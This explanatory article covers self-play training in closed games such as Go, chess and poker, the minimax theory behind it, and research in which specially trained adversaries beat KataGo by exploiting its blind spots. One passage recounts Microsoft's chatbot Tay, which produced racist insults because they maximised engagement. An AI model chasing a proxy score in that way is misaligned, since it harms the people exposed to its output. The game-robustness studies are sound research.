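# Self-play in closed games and rehearsal against opponents who adapt

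## What is self-play, and why did it suit Go, chess and poker?

Self-play trains a computer program by having it play a game against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In the 1950s the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself, and in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, used self-play to bring a backgammon program to the level of human experts, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018).

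The best-known results came from the AI company DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) treats the match as a turning point for the whole field. AlphaGo first learned from positions in human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, practised only against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

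Go, chess and poker are closed games, meaning that the rules are fixed and known, every legal move can be listed, scoring is exact, and players can start over as often as they like. Most contests that people want to practise for are open, meaning that the rules, moves or participants can change partway through, as in a price war, a negotiation or a military campaign. How much of the success in Go carries over to open contests depends on how much the learning relied on the game being closed.

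### Policies, payoffs and simulators

A policy is a rule that gives a player's move, or the probability of each possible move, in every situation. For example, "always answer a check by moving the king if possible" is part of a chess policy. Training by self-play means repeatedly replacing the policy with a better one.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, because the two players' results always add up to zero. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects serve two years each if both lie to the police and seven years each if both confess. The total punishment depends on what they choose, so both can lose at once. The zero-sum property is convenient for self-play because one program can play both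 sides using a single number for each position. For example, a position worth +0.3 to White is worth −0.3 to Black.

A simulator is a program that computes what happens after each move, which makes it possible to practice without a real contest. A chess simulator is a short program that takes a position and a move, applies the rules, and returns the next position or the final result.

Games also differ in what the players can see. In Go, both players see every stone, which makes it a game of perfect information. In Texas Hold'em poker, each player holds private cards, so a player can't tell which of many possible hands an opponent has.

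### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero is DeepMind's general version of AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), training a separate copy for each game. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters, written θ. The network takes a board position s and outputs a list p of probabilities, one for each move, and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result for the player to move. The parameters are random at the start, so AlphaZero initially plays at random.

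Before each move the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. In training it ran 800 simulated lines of play per move. In each line, the search favours moves that earlier lines rarely visited, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good estimates so far. At the end of the line the network estimates how good the position reached is, and the search averages that estimate into its record for each move that led there. After 800 lines, the program divides the number of visits to each available move by the total. This gives a second list of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it rests on looking ahead. The program draws its move from π, switches sides, and repeats the process until the game ends.

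The rules then give the result z: −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the finished game now comes with two training targets, the search probabilities π and the result z, and the program adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the result. The middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 0.05 and estimates the position at +0.2. The search spends 300 of its 800 lines on the sacrifice, and the program plays it and loses. Training still moves the probability of the sacrifice up towards 300/800, or 0.375, but moves the estimate down towards −1. The result therefore affects the choice of moves indirectly, by correcting the estimates, which steers later searches away from bad sacrifices.

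The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of its games against the current best one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest parameters.

AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, or about 1,360 games a second. Some 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated the games and another 64 trained the network. Shogi took 24 million games, and Go 21 million. AlphaZero then played 100 games, at a fixed minute per move, against Stockfish, a champion chess program built on human expertise. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarised a later evaluation against Stockfish that allowed three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of those 1,000 games and lost six. It also won 91.2% of its games against the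 shogi champion Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. Chess programs had been stronger than any human for about two decades by then, and AlphaZero was novel because its designers had to supply so little knowledge of the game.

### What the closed game supplies

They did have to put in the rules. According to the list of domain knowledge that Silver and colleagues published, the search uses the rules to compute each new position, recognise the end of a game and score it. Precision matters because errors accumulate. A simulator that gave the right next position 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get a line of 50 moves entirely right only about 60% of the time.

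The list of moves is also complete. For chess, the network has 4,672 outputs, one for each combination of a starting square and a type of movement, and the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero in each position. For Go, it needs 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. If a move isn't on the list, the network can't give it a probability, the search never tries it, and training never covers it. This doesn't weaken the program in chess, because the opponent must choose from the same list, so even a strong move that the program didn't expect is on it.

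A program that learns by self-play can lose without lasting harm. It starts with random moves and loses in many different ways, but after each defeat the pieces go back to their starting squares, and no outside opponent has learned from its mistakes. It can also play a great many games quickly. The method depends on this because the network needs an enormous number of examples to estimate positions it has never met. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million.

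Scoring in these games is instant, exact and indisputable. In chess, winning under the rules is the whole aim, so the score measures what the player is meant to achieve. Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can happen when the score measures something else. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 to engage people, but the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that racist insults turned out to be the best way to maximise engagement. Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day.

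Self-play gives the learner an opponent of its own strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and cannot tell from the results which moves were less bad. Against an equal, a small improvement changes who wins. Because the same program plays both sides, the opponent gains the improvement too. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that whatever the learner discovers, "your opponent immediately uses it against you". The difficulty of practice therefore rises with the learner's skill, without a human trainer to arrange it.

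### Poker hides cards, not rules

Poker players can't see each other's cards, and for a long time this made poker look like a different kind of problem from chess, where both players see the whole board. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against four professionals and finished $1.7 million ahead after 20 days.

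Poker hides only a narrow range of information. A player with two private cards knows that the opponent's two come from the remaining 50, which leaves 1,225 possible hands, all equally likely before anyone bets. The deck, the order of betting and the ranking of hands are common knowledge. In practice games the simulator deals both hands, so it can score every deal exactly, but each side's policy may depend only on what that side could see. Zhang and colleagues give the standard term, "information set", for a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart and must therefore treat alike.

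Hidden cards change what a good policy looks like. A player who bets heavily only with strong cards reveals them, and the opponent folds. Good players therefore bluff some of the time, and the policy has to specify probabilities instead of a single best move. For this reason, poker programs use different algorithms from AlphaZero's and aim for a minimax policy, the one with the best guaranteed average result whatever the opponent does. But everything on the list above still applies to poker. Players don't know which cards their opponents hold, but they know all the possibilities and the starting odds of each.

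### Closed does not mean easy

Mathematics, like board games, can have fixed rules and exact scoring. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician writes a proof as code, and a checking program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A slide at a mathematics conference in January 2025, reproduced in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), read: "Proofs are amenable to chess techniques." Self-play's success does not show that board games are trivial, or that AI is limited to problems with fixed rules.

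In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He made it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for human readers (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Mathematicians certified it within a day, before anybody could have understood it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the intended theorem, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

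Experts also had to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which no proof checker can do. So even here, people had to confirm that the closed game represented the problem they cared about. They could do this because the statement is short and doesn't change.

Exact scoring also doesn't guarantee that an AI can solve a problem. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to 372 major open problems in October 2026, but its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. The comparison with self-play is also limited, because Alpöge spent months working with Claude and guiding it as an expert, and there was no second player. For the present question, a conjecture's difficulty matters less than the fact that it does not change while someone works on it. The Riemann hypothesis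 went unsolved for over a century and a half, but mathematicians' attempts never changed the problem.

### An open contest beside the list

Suppose a supermarket chain in a price war with a rival wants to rehearse its plan in a simulation, with prices as moves and profit as the score. The simulation lets the rival cut prices. In reality, the rival can also buy the dairy that supplies both chains, complain to the competition authority, or start a delivery service, and the designers may have thought of none of these. An action that the opponent can take in reality but that is missing from the simulator is an unlisted move. A foreign discount chain may also enter the market halfway through. Profits arrive months later and depend on the weather and wages as well as the plan. If the plan fails, customers and rivals remember it.

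| | Chess and Go | Poker | Machine-checked proof | Price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: law and market can change |
| Complete list of moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free restarts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instant, exact scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: late and mixed with other causes |
| Cheap repetition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in simulation |
| Opponent of equal strength | Yes, a copy | Yes, a copy | No opponent | A copy, which may not act like the rival |
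| Everything in view | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Contests can be more or less closed, depending partly on the institutions around them. A chess player could in principle bribe the arbiter or distract the opponent, but arbiters and federations keep the game closed. Similarly, a well-policed market is closer to a closed game than a civil war is.

A simulation of the price war could have every feature marked "yes" in the chess column, including exact rules, a full list of moves, free restarts and an opponent of matching strength. A program could play millions of rounds in it and become very good at the simulation, but that skill might not carry over to the real price war. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the successes of self-play had all come in settings where "you can perfectly simulate the world". Her own robots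 learned basic physics from imperfect simulations, but they still needed real practice to screw on a bottle cap because the simulators missed the details of how surfaces touch.

A simulator with gaps can therefore still be useful, at least for bottle caps. Gaps are a bigger problem against a rival, who can find one and exploit it. Programs can also learn a simulator from experience, but a learned simulator can have gaps too. What, then, does a program learn from practising in an incomplete simulator?

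## What does self-play guarantee against a new opponent?

Even in a simulator without gaps, a program that practises only against copies of itself never plays the opponent it will eventually face. This practice can still prepare it for a new opponent in two-player zero-sum games, because these games have a policy with a guaranteed average result against every possible opponent. The mathematician John von Neumann proved this in a theorem published in 1928.

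### The minimax theorem

Let p be the first player's policy, q the second player's, and u(p, q) the first player's average result when the two meet. Suppose the first player must announce p in advance, and the second player then chooses the best response, meaning the policy that does best against that particular p. The first player should announce the policy that leaves the most after this reply. The result is the maximum over p of the minimum over q, or "max-min". If the second player must announce first instead, the first player gets the "min-max". Knowing the other side's policy can't hurt, so max-min is never larger than min-max. Von Neumann proved that the two are equal if each player has finitely many moves and may choose among them at random:

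max_p min_q u(p, q) = min_q max_p u(p, q)

This common number is the value of the game, and a policy that secures it is a minimax policy. A player could publish the policy's probabilities and still secure that value, as long as the random draws stayed secret. The theorem also covers chess and two-player poker, because one can treat a complete plan for the game as a single move, although nobody could write out all the plans.

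### Two targets and one guard

An attacker chooses between target A, worth 3, and target B, worth 1. A defender can guard only one of them, and a guarded target yields nothing. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Attacker's average gain | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker always picks A | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker always picks B | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker picks A with probability 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

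The theorem fails here without randomness. An attacker who has to announce a target first gets 0 whichever target they choose, so max-min is 0. A defender who has to announce first will guard A and lose 1, so min-max is 1.

Suppose the attacker picks A with probability p. If the defender guards A, the attacker gains only from B and averages 1 − p. If the defender guards B, the attacker averages 3p. The attacker's guarantee is the smaller of these two numbers, and it is largest when they are equal. Setting 3p = 1 − p gives p = 1/4 and an average of 3/4. If the defender guards A with probability q, the attacker averages 3(1 − q) by picking A and q by picking B. The defender minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, which gives q = 3/4 and the same average of 3/4, as the theorem implies.

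The attacker should therefore choose A, the richer target, only a quarter of the time, because a sensible defender mostly guards it. An attacker who always chooses A does well until the defender notices, and from then on gets 0.

Exploitability measures this kind of weakness as the amount by which a policy's result against the opponent's best response falls short of the minimax guarantee. For the attacker who always picks A, it is 3/4 − 0 = 3/4. An attacker who tosses a coin averages 1/2 against a defender who always guards A, so the exploitability is 1/4. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) uses a version that averages the shortfalls of both sides. A defender who tosses a coin loses 3/2 on average to an attacker who always picks A, which is 3/4 more than the minimax guarantee, so the coin-tossing pair scores (1/4 + 3/4)/2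 = 1/2. If a pair scores zero, no opponent can do better than tie with it on average when the players take turns on each side.

### Why naive self-play can go round in circles

The simplest kind of self-play trains each new version to beat the current one. Suppose the attacker always picks A. The defender learns to guard A, so the attacker switches to B. The defender then guards B, the attacker returns to A, the defender follows, and the cycle repeats. Each change improves play against the current opponent, but whenever training stops, the attacker has a guarantee of 0. Rock-paper-scissors has the same cycle, with paper replacing rock, scissors replacing paper, and rock replacing scissors.

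Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the problem to self-play's implicit assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. This holds in a transitive game, where each policy has a rating and the result depends only on the difference between ratings. It fails in a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, where no such ratings are possible. They proved that any game of the type they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and note that few games are purely one or the other. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited forces among battlefields, methods that trained a population of policies did far better than plain self-play.

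Cycles are a particular danger when players move simultaneously or hide information, because opponents can then easily exploit a predictable player. In chess, the opponent sees each move before replying, so players don't need to choose moves at random to hide them.

### Averaging out the cycle

In fictitious play, which George W. Brown proposed in 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all the opponent's earlier policies. In the target game, the attacker picks A if the defender has guarded it less than three quarters of the time so far, and B if the defender has guarded A more than that. The defender guards A whenever the attacker has picked it more than a quarter of the time. Each side exploits the other's departures from the minimax probabilities, which pushes the attacker's average rate of picking A towards 1/4 and the defender's average rate of guarding it towards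 3/4. The averages settle, but each side's latest choice still jumps between A and B. To play the average, a program can draw one of its earlier versions at random before each game and use it for the whole game.

Fictitious play can take a lot of computation in a large game, because finding each best response is a full training problem and the method may need a great many of them.

Regret matching needs much less calculation. After each round, the player calculates each move's regret, which is how much better that move would have done than the one played. In the next round, the player chooses each move with a probability proportional to its total regret so far, counting negative totals as zero. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The player opens with rock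 and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, for a regret of 0 − (−1) = 1, and scissors would have won, for a regret of 1 − (−1) = 2. The player then happens to choose scissors and loses to rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

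These probabilities vary widely, and an opponent who knew the method could compute and exploit them. But if both players use regret matching, their average policies converge to one third for each move.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) extends the idea to long games with hidden cards. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues gave each information set, such as one hand of cards after one sequence of bets, its own running totals of regret. If the program folded in a practice hand, for example, it computes what a call would have earned and weights the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that situation.

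The program can make this calculation because its opponent is a copy of itself, so it can look up how the copy would have answered any bet. The supermarket in a price war can't do this because it never learns how its rival would have answered a price it didn't charge.

### What the theorems cover

The link between low regret and the minimax guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let U be the first player's average result over all practice rounds, and let p̄ and q̄ be the two players' average policies. If the first player's average regret is below some small number ε, no fixed policy would have earned more than U + ε against the opponent's past play, so

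max_p u(p, q̄) < U + ε

The second player's low regret gives, in the same way,

min_q u(p̄, q) > U − ε

The value of the game lies between the two left-hand sides, which are less than 2ε apart, so each average policy's guarantee is within 2ε of the best possible. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved a bound on regret under CFR that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

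The proof uses the same number U for both players' results, which is valid only if there are two players and one's gain is the other's loss. Mathematicians have therefore proved only that, in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the average policies of fictitious play and CFR converge on minimax policies. The proofs don't cover the latest policy in training, or any game other than the one in the simulator.

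Poker researchers encountered that last restriction early. Two-player limit hold'em, in which bets have a fixed size, has about 9 × 10^17 states. Zinkevich and colleagues reduced it to 1.65 × 10^12 states by treating similar hands as identical, then ran two billion rounds of CFR in under 14 days. Within the simplified game, no opponent could win more than 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand on average against the resulting policy, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds. They warned that an opponent could still exploit differences between hands that the simplification ignored.

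A program that practises in an incomplete simulator can learn a policy that is almost impossible to exploit there but easy to exploit in the real game, even when the real game's rules are fully known. This has happened in no-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) describes a quick way to search for a bot's weaknesses and reports results for several leading programs, including the second and third best in that year's computer poker competition. All of them were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, which loses an average of three quarters of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand. Programs that lumped similar cards together could lose more than three big blinds a hand. Programs that kept the cards distinct had to practise with only a few bet sizes, and opponents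 could exploit them by betting other amounts.

### What neural networks only approximate

In large games, programmers also have to replace tables of regrets with neural networks, which estimate values for situations that never came up in training. The convergence proofs don't apply to these estimates. AlphaZero always uses its latest parameters instead of averaging its past policies.

Neural versions of the averaging methods exist, and most specialists expected them to beat naive self-play in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues tested this in five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, including a form of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's marks. In 7,000 training runs, neural methods based on fictitious play, CFR and a related approach did no better than general-purpose reinforcement learning in self-play, and usually did worse.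 The general-purpose methods were carefully tuned, including a stronger than usual reward for keeping choices random. Rudolph and colleagues stress that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each averaging method, and that longer training might change the ranking. Their results still suggest that naive self-play works better than the rock-paper-scissors example implies, and that the theory behind a method is a poor guide to how well its neural version will perform.

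In bigger games nobody can compute exploitability exactly. Instead, researchers usually freeze the finished policy and train a new program solely to beat it. If the new program wins, the weakness is real, but if it fails, a better attacker might still succeed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a test for a fighting game. Most policies trained with two-player methods were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. In matches against people, these policies defended themselves sensibly when attacked, but people could still beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and landing well-timed low kicks. Researchers have also beaten top Go programs with specially trained opponents.

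### When the other player is a partner

Suppose two players must each pull the left or the right lever without talking. If they pull the same one, both score 1; otherwise both score 0. One pair of programs trains together and settles on the left lever. Another pair, trained separately, settles on the right. Each pair scores 1 together, but if the pairs swap partners, all four programs score 0.

Each pair trained successfully and reached a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing policy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, it doesn't matter if two programs find different equilibria, because their minimax policies still form an equilibrium when paired. It matters in the lever game because policies from different equilibria don't form an equilibrium when paired.

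Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested a version with ten levers, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. Self-play programs learned to agree on one of the nine and scored 1 with their training partners, but failed with programs from separate training runs. Two strangers who each pick at random among the nine levers match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do better to choose the lever worth 0.9, because it's the only one that stands out, but self-play would never choose it. Hu and colleagues got programs to choose it by randomly relabelling the interchangeable levers for each partner during training, so that the pair couldn't rely on a private convention. This works if the designers know which features are interchangeable and the stranger reasons similarly.

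Levers are a toy example, but drivers who have to choose between keeping left and keeping right face the same problem. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes how self-play commonly produces arbitrary conventions that work only among programs trained together.

In the 2025 Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm and later joined OpenAI, argued that self-play suits Go because Go is a two-player zero-sum game. In such games self-play converges on a minimax policy, which is what a player wants. Outside such games, he said, that is "actually not a useful policy anymore". He was objecting to the expectation, which he said many people hold, that language models will follow AlphaGo's path from human examples to searching ahead during play and finally to self-play. Language models had already taken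 the first two steps, so self-play looked like the next one, and perhaps the last one needed for superintelligence.

The two-lever game supports Brown's claim. A player who treats the partner as an enemy can guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin, which is a poor score when both players want to match. Self-play doesn't guarantee even that, because it can produce a program that always pulls the left lever, which scores 0 with a partner who always pulls the right. Brown had encountered a more complex version of this problem in Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, where he found that a program had to adapt to the people it was playing with.

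He also pointed out that making a task zero-sum can produce the wrong kind of practice. If one model invents mathematics problems and is rewarded whenever a second model fails to solve them, the first could win by asking for products of 30-digit numbers, which are hard but teach nothing of interest. His point concerns what a program should aim for, and he claimed only that self-play won't be as easy outside games like Go, not that it is useless there. He overstated one detail by calling convergence on the minimax policy "guaranteed", which is true of CFR's average policy but not of the neural networks that play Go.

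### Success without a guarantee

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm took self-play beyond the two-player case with Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. The game is still zero-sum, but with more than two players an equilibrium policy no longer protects the player using it, because one opponent's mistake can benefit another opponent. Brown and Sandholm illustrate a further difficulty with lemonade sellers on a ring, each of whom wants to be as far as possible from the others. There are infinitely many equilibria, one for each evenly spaced arrangement. If each seller works out a different one and takes a place in it, the sellers will almost certainly not end up evenly spaced.

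Pluribus used a variant of CFR to learn a rough policy for the whole game, which took eight days and about $144 of computing at 2019 prices. During play, it recalculated its policy for the current situation. If an opponent bet $150 and Pluribus had trained only with bets of $100 and $200, it could calculate a response during the hand, which addressed one of the weaknesses of the earlier bots.

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13. Each had won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals shared $50,000 according to their results, and every player kept the same alias throughout, so the humans could study the program's habits. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate against such opponents,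 but the estimate is imprecise. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from just below zero to nearly ten.

In a second format, one professional faced five copies of Pluribus. The copies couldn't collude, because the program doesn't adapt to its opponents and isn't told who they are. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each and together lost 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, later reported that Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best player of this form of poker, lost 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error was 1.0, so the match doesn't show whether he or Pluribus was better.

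Together, the matches are good evidence that self-play can produce a very strong player even without a theoretical guarantee. It is less clear how far this extends beyond poker. Poker players have little chance to communicate or collude, so a program can do well by treating everyone else as a separate opponent. Facebook AI acknowledged that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple coordination games.

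### What a safe policy gives up

The minimax attacker in the target game averages 3/4 against every defender, even one who always guards B. An attacker who always picked A would earn 3 against that defender. Minimax play guarantees an average against the strongest opponents, but it wins less than it could from weak ones.

In poker, a minimax policy still beats weak players, because many mistakes lose money even against an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them, but it wins less than a human expert would. According to Brown, a good human player can assess an opponent within a dozen hands. Poker programs in the mid-2010s needed about 10,000. He said in 2025 that the number had since come down, but that learning quickly about an opponent was still a big challenge.

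Exploiting an opponent also leaves a player open to being exploited. Brown's example is a rock-paper-scissors opponent who has thrown paper five times in a row. Scissors would beat a sixth paper, but the opponent may have been baiting that reply and may throw rock next.

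## Can a self-play champion be beaten under unchanged rules?

The poker bots of the mid-2010s were easy to exploit partly because they had practised in a simplified version of the game. Go is a cleaner test because a Go program practises in exactly the game it will play. If an opponent can still beat it reliably, the cause can't be a difference between the practice game and the real one.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) ran this test on KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. By the time of the test, it had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day).

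### Training an opponent for one program

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a program meant to beat one particular opponent, by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly. This adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The adversary's search also had to change. When AlphaZero looks ahead, it uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense if the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict those replies instead. This required being able to run a copy of KataGo, but not access to its parameters.

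The adversary began with random parameters and would have lost every game to the finished KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against an early version from KataGo's training. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually they also let KataGo search further ahead.

Their first successful adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, an area counts for nobody if it contains stones of both colours. The adversary left a few stones in areas that KataGo dominated. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo had used.

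This weakness was easy to fix. Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But another adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary builds a group that KataGo surrounds with a large ring of its own stones, and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

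| Lines of play KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 lines. Searching ten million takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, so searching further helps but isn't a practical defence. The adversary searched only 600 lines, and letting it search more didn't improve its results, so it wasn't winning by calculating further ahead. Its training took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's.

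### Beating the champion and losing to amateurs

The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, although people usually treat skill at Go as a single ranking. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as the players improve, so cycles should matter little at KataGo's level. That may still be true when strong players meet each other, but a player who is weak in general can still beat a particular strong opponent.

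A likely reason self-play missed the weakness over so many games is that both players shared it. To punish a mistaken judgement about rings, one copy of KataGo would have to aim for the capture, but its network also rated the ring as safe, so its search was unlikely to explore those moves. Self-play removes the weaknesses that a copy tends to come across, but it can leave one that neither copy is likely to test.

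People could use the attack too. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players reproduced the attack against several other leading programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

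The trained adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't practised on. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, whereas a person who understood the strategy could adjust it to a new opponent. Professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner for years, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before a program found it.

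### Three defences and their attackers

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack had already begun. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated program, even when KataGo searched only 32 lines per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against updated versions. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo searching 4,096 lines per move, still by capturing rings.

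Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period, along with two others.

| Defence | New attack | Lines searched by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same, with more positions added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
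| Same | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | Ring around several small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

Unlike the other attacks, the gift attack doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then can't capture a stone back because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had trained with this rule in its simulator, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, but that didn't ensure that it learned the rule's consequences. Training this attacker took 6% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attack becomes much less effective when KataGo searches further, unlike the best ring attacks.

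In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final defender beat every earlier adversary in the series. The last adversary, trained with 26% of the defender's computing, still won 42% of its games against a defender searching 65,536 lines. A separate adversary that had never trained against the intermediate versions won 81% against a defender searching 512 lines, with less than 5% of the defender's computing. It won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 lines, so the defence did make attacks harder. The search for new attacks to practise against limited the defence, because it took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

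The last defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by building up from small local patterns. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a test for safe groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but also lost to ring attacks. This leaves self-play as a likely cause, although a general limitation of neural networks could also explain the result.

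KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *beyond the board exploring ai robustness through go* that two of the five attacks, the long ring and the attack on the transformer, are versions of the original one. This is arguably worse for the defence than five independent weaknesses would be, because KataGo trained on many examples and still failed on new variants, while a novice who has heard the idea once can cope with rings of any shape.

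Other researchers have since combined the two designs in one network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) includes tests of this network against Wang and colleagues' original adversary. That is an easier test than facing a new adversary, since KataGo's updates had also stopped the original before new adversaries defeated the updated versions.

In *go lives*, Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse, who says that by 2026 the familiar ring attacks no longer worked on KataGo. Morse believes that many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand, but finds them uninteresting because developers can train each one away. That is reasonable if the aim is to build a better Go program over several years, but less comforting for someone who relies on the program in a single contest, because developers can train away a weakness only after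 someone has revealed it.

### Studying KataGo at home

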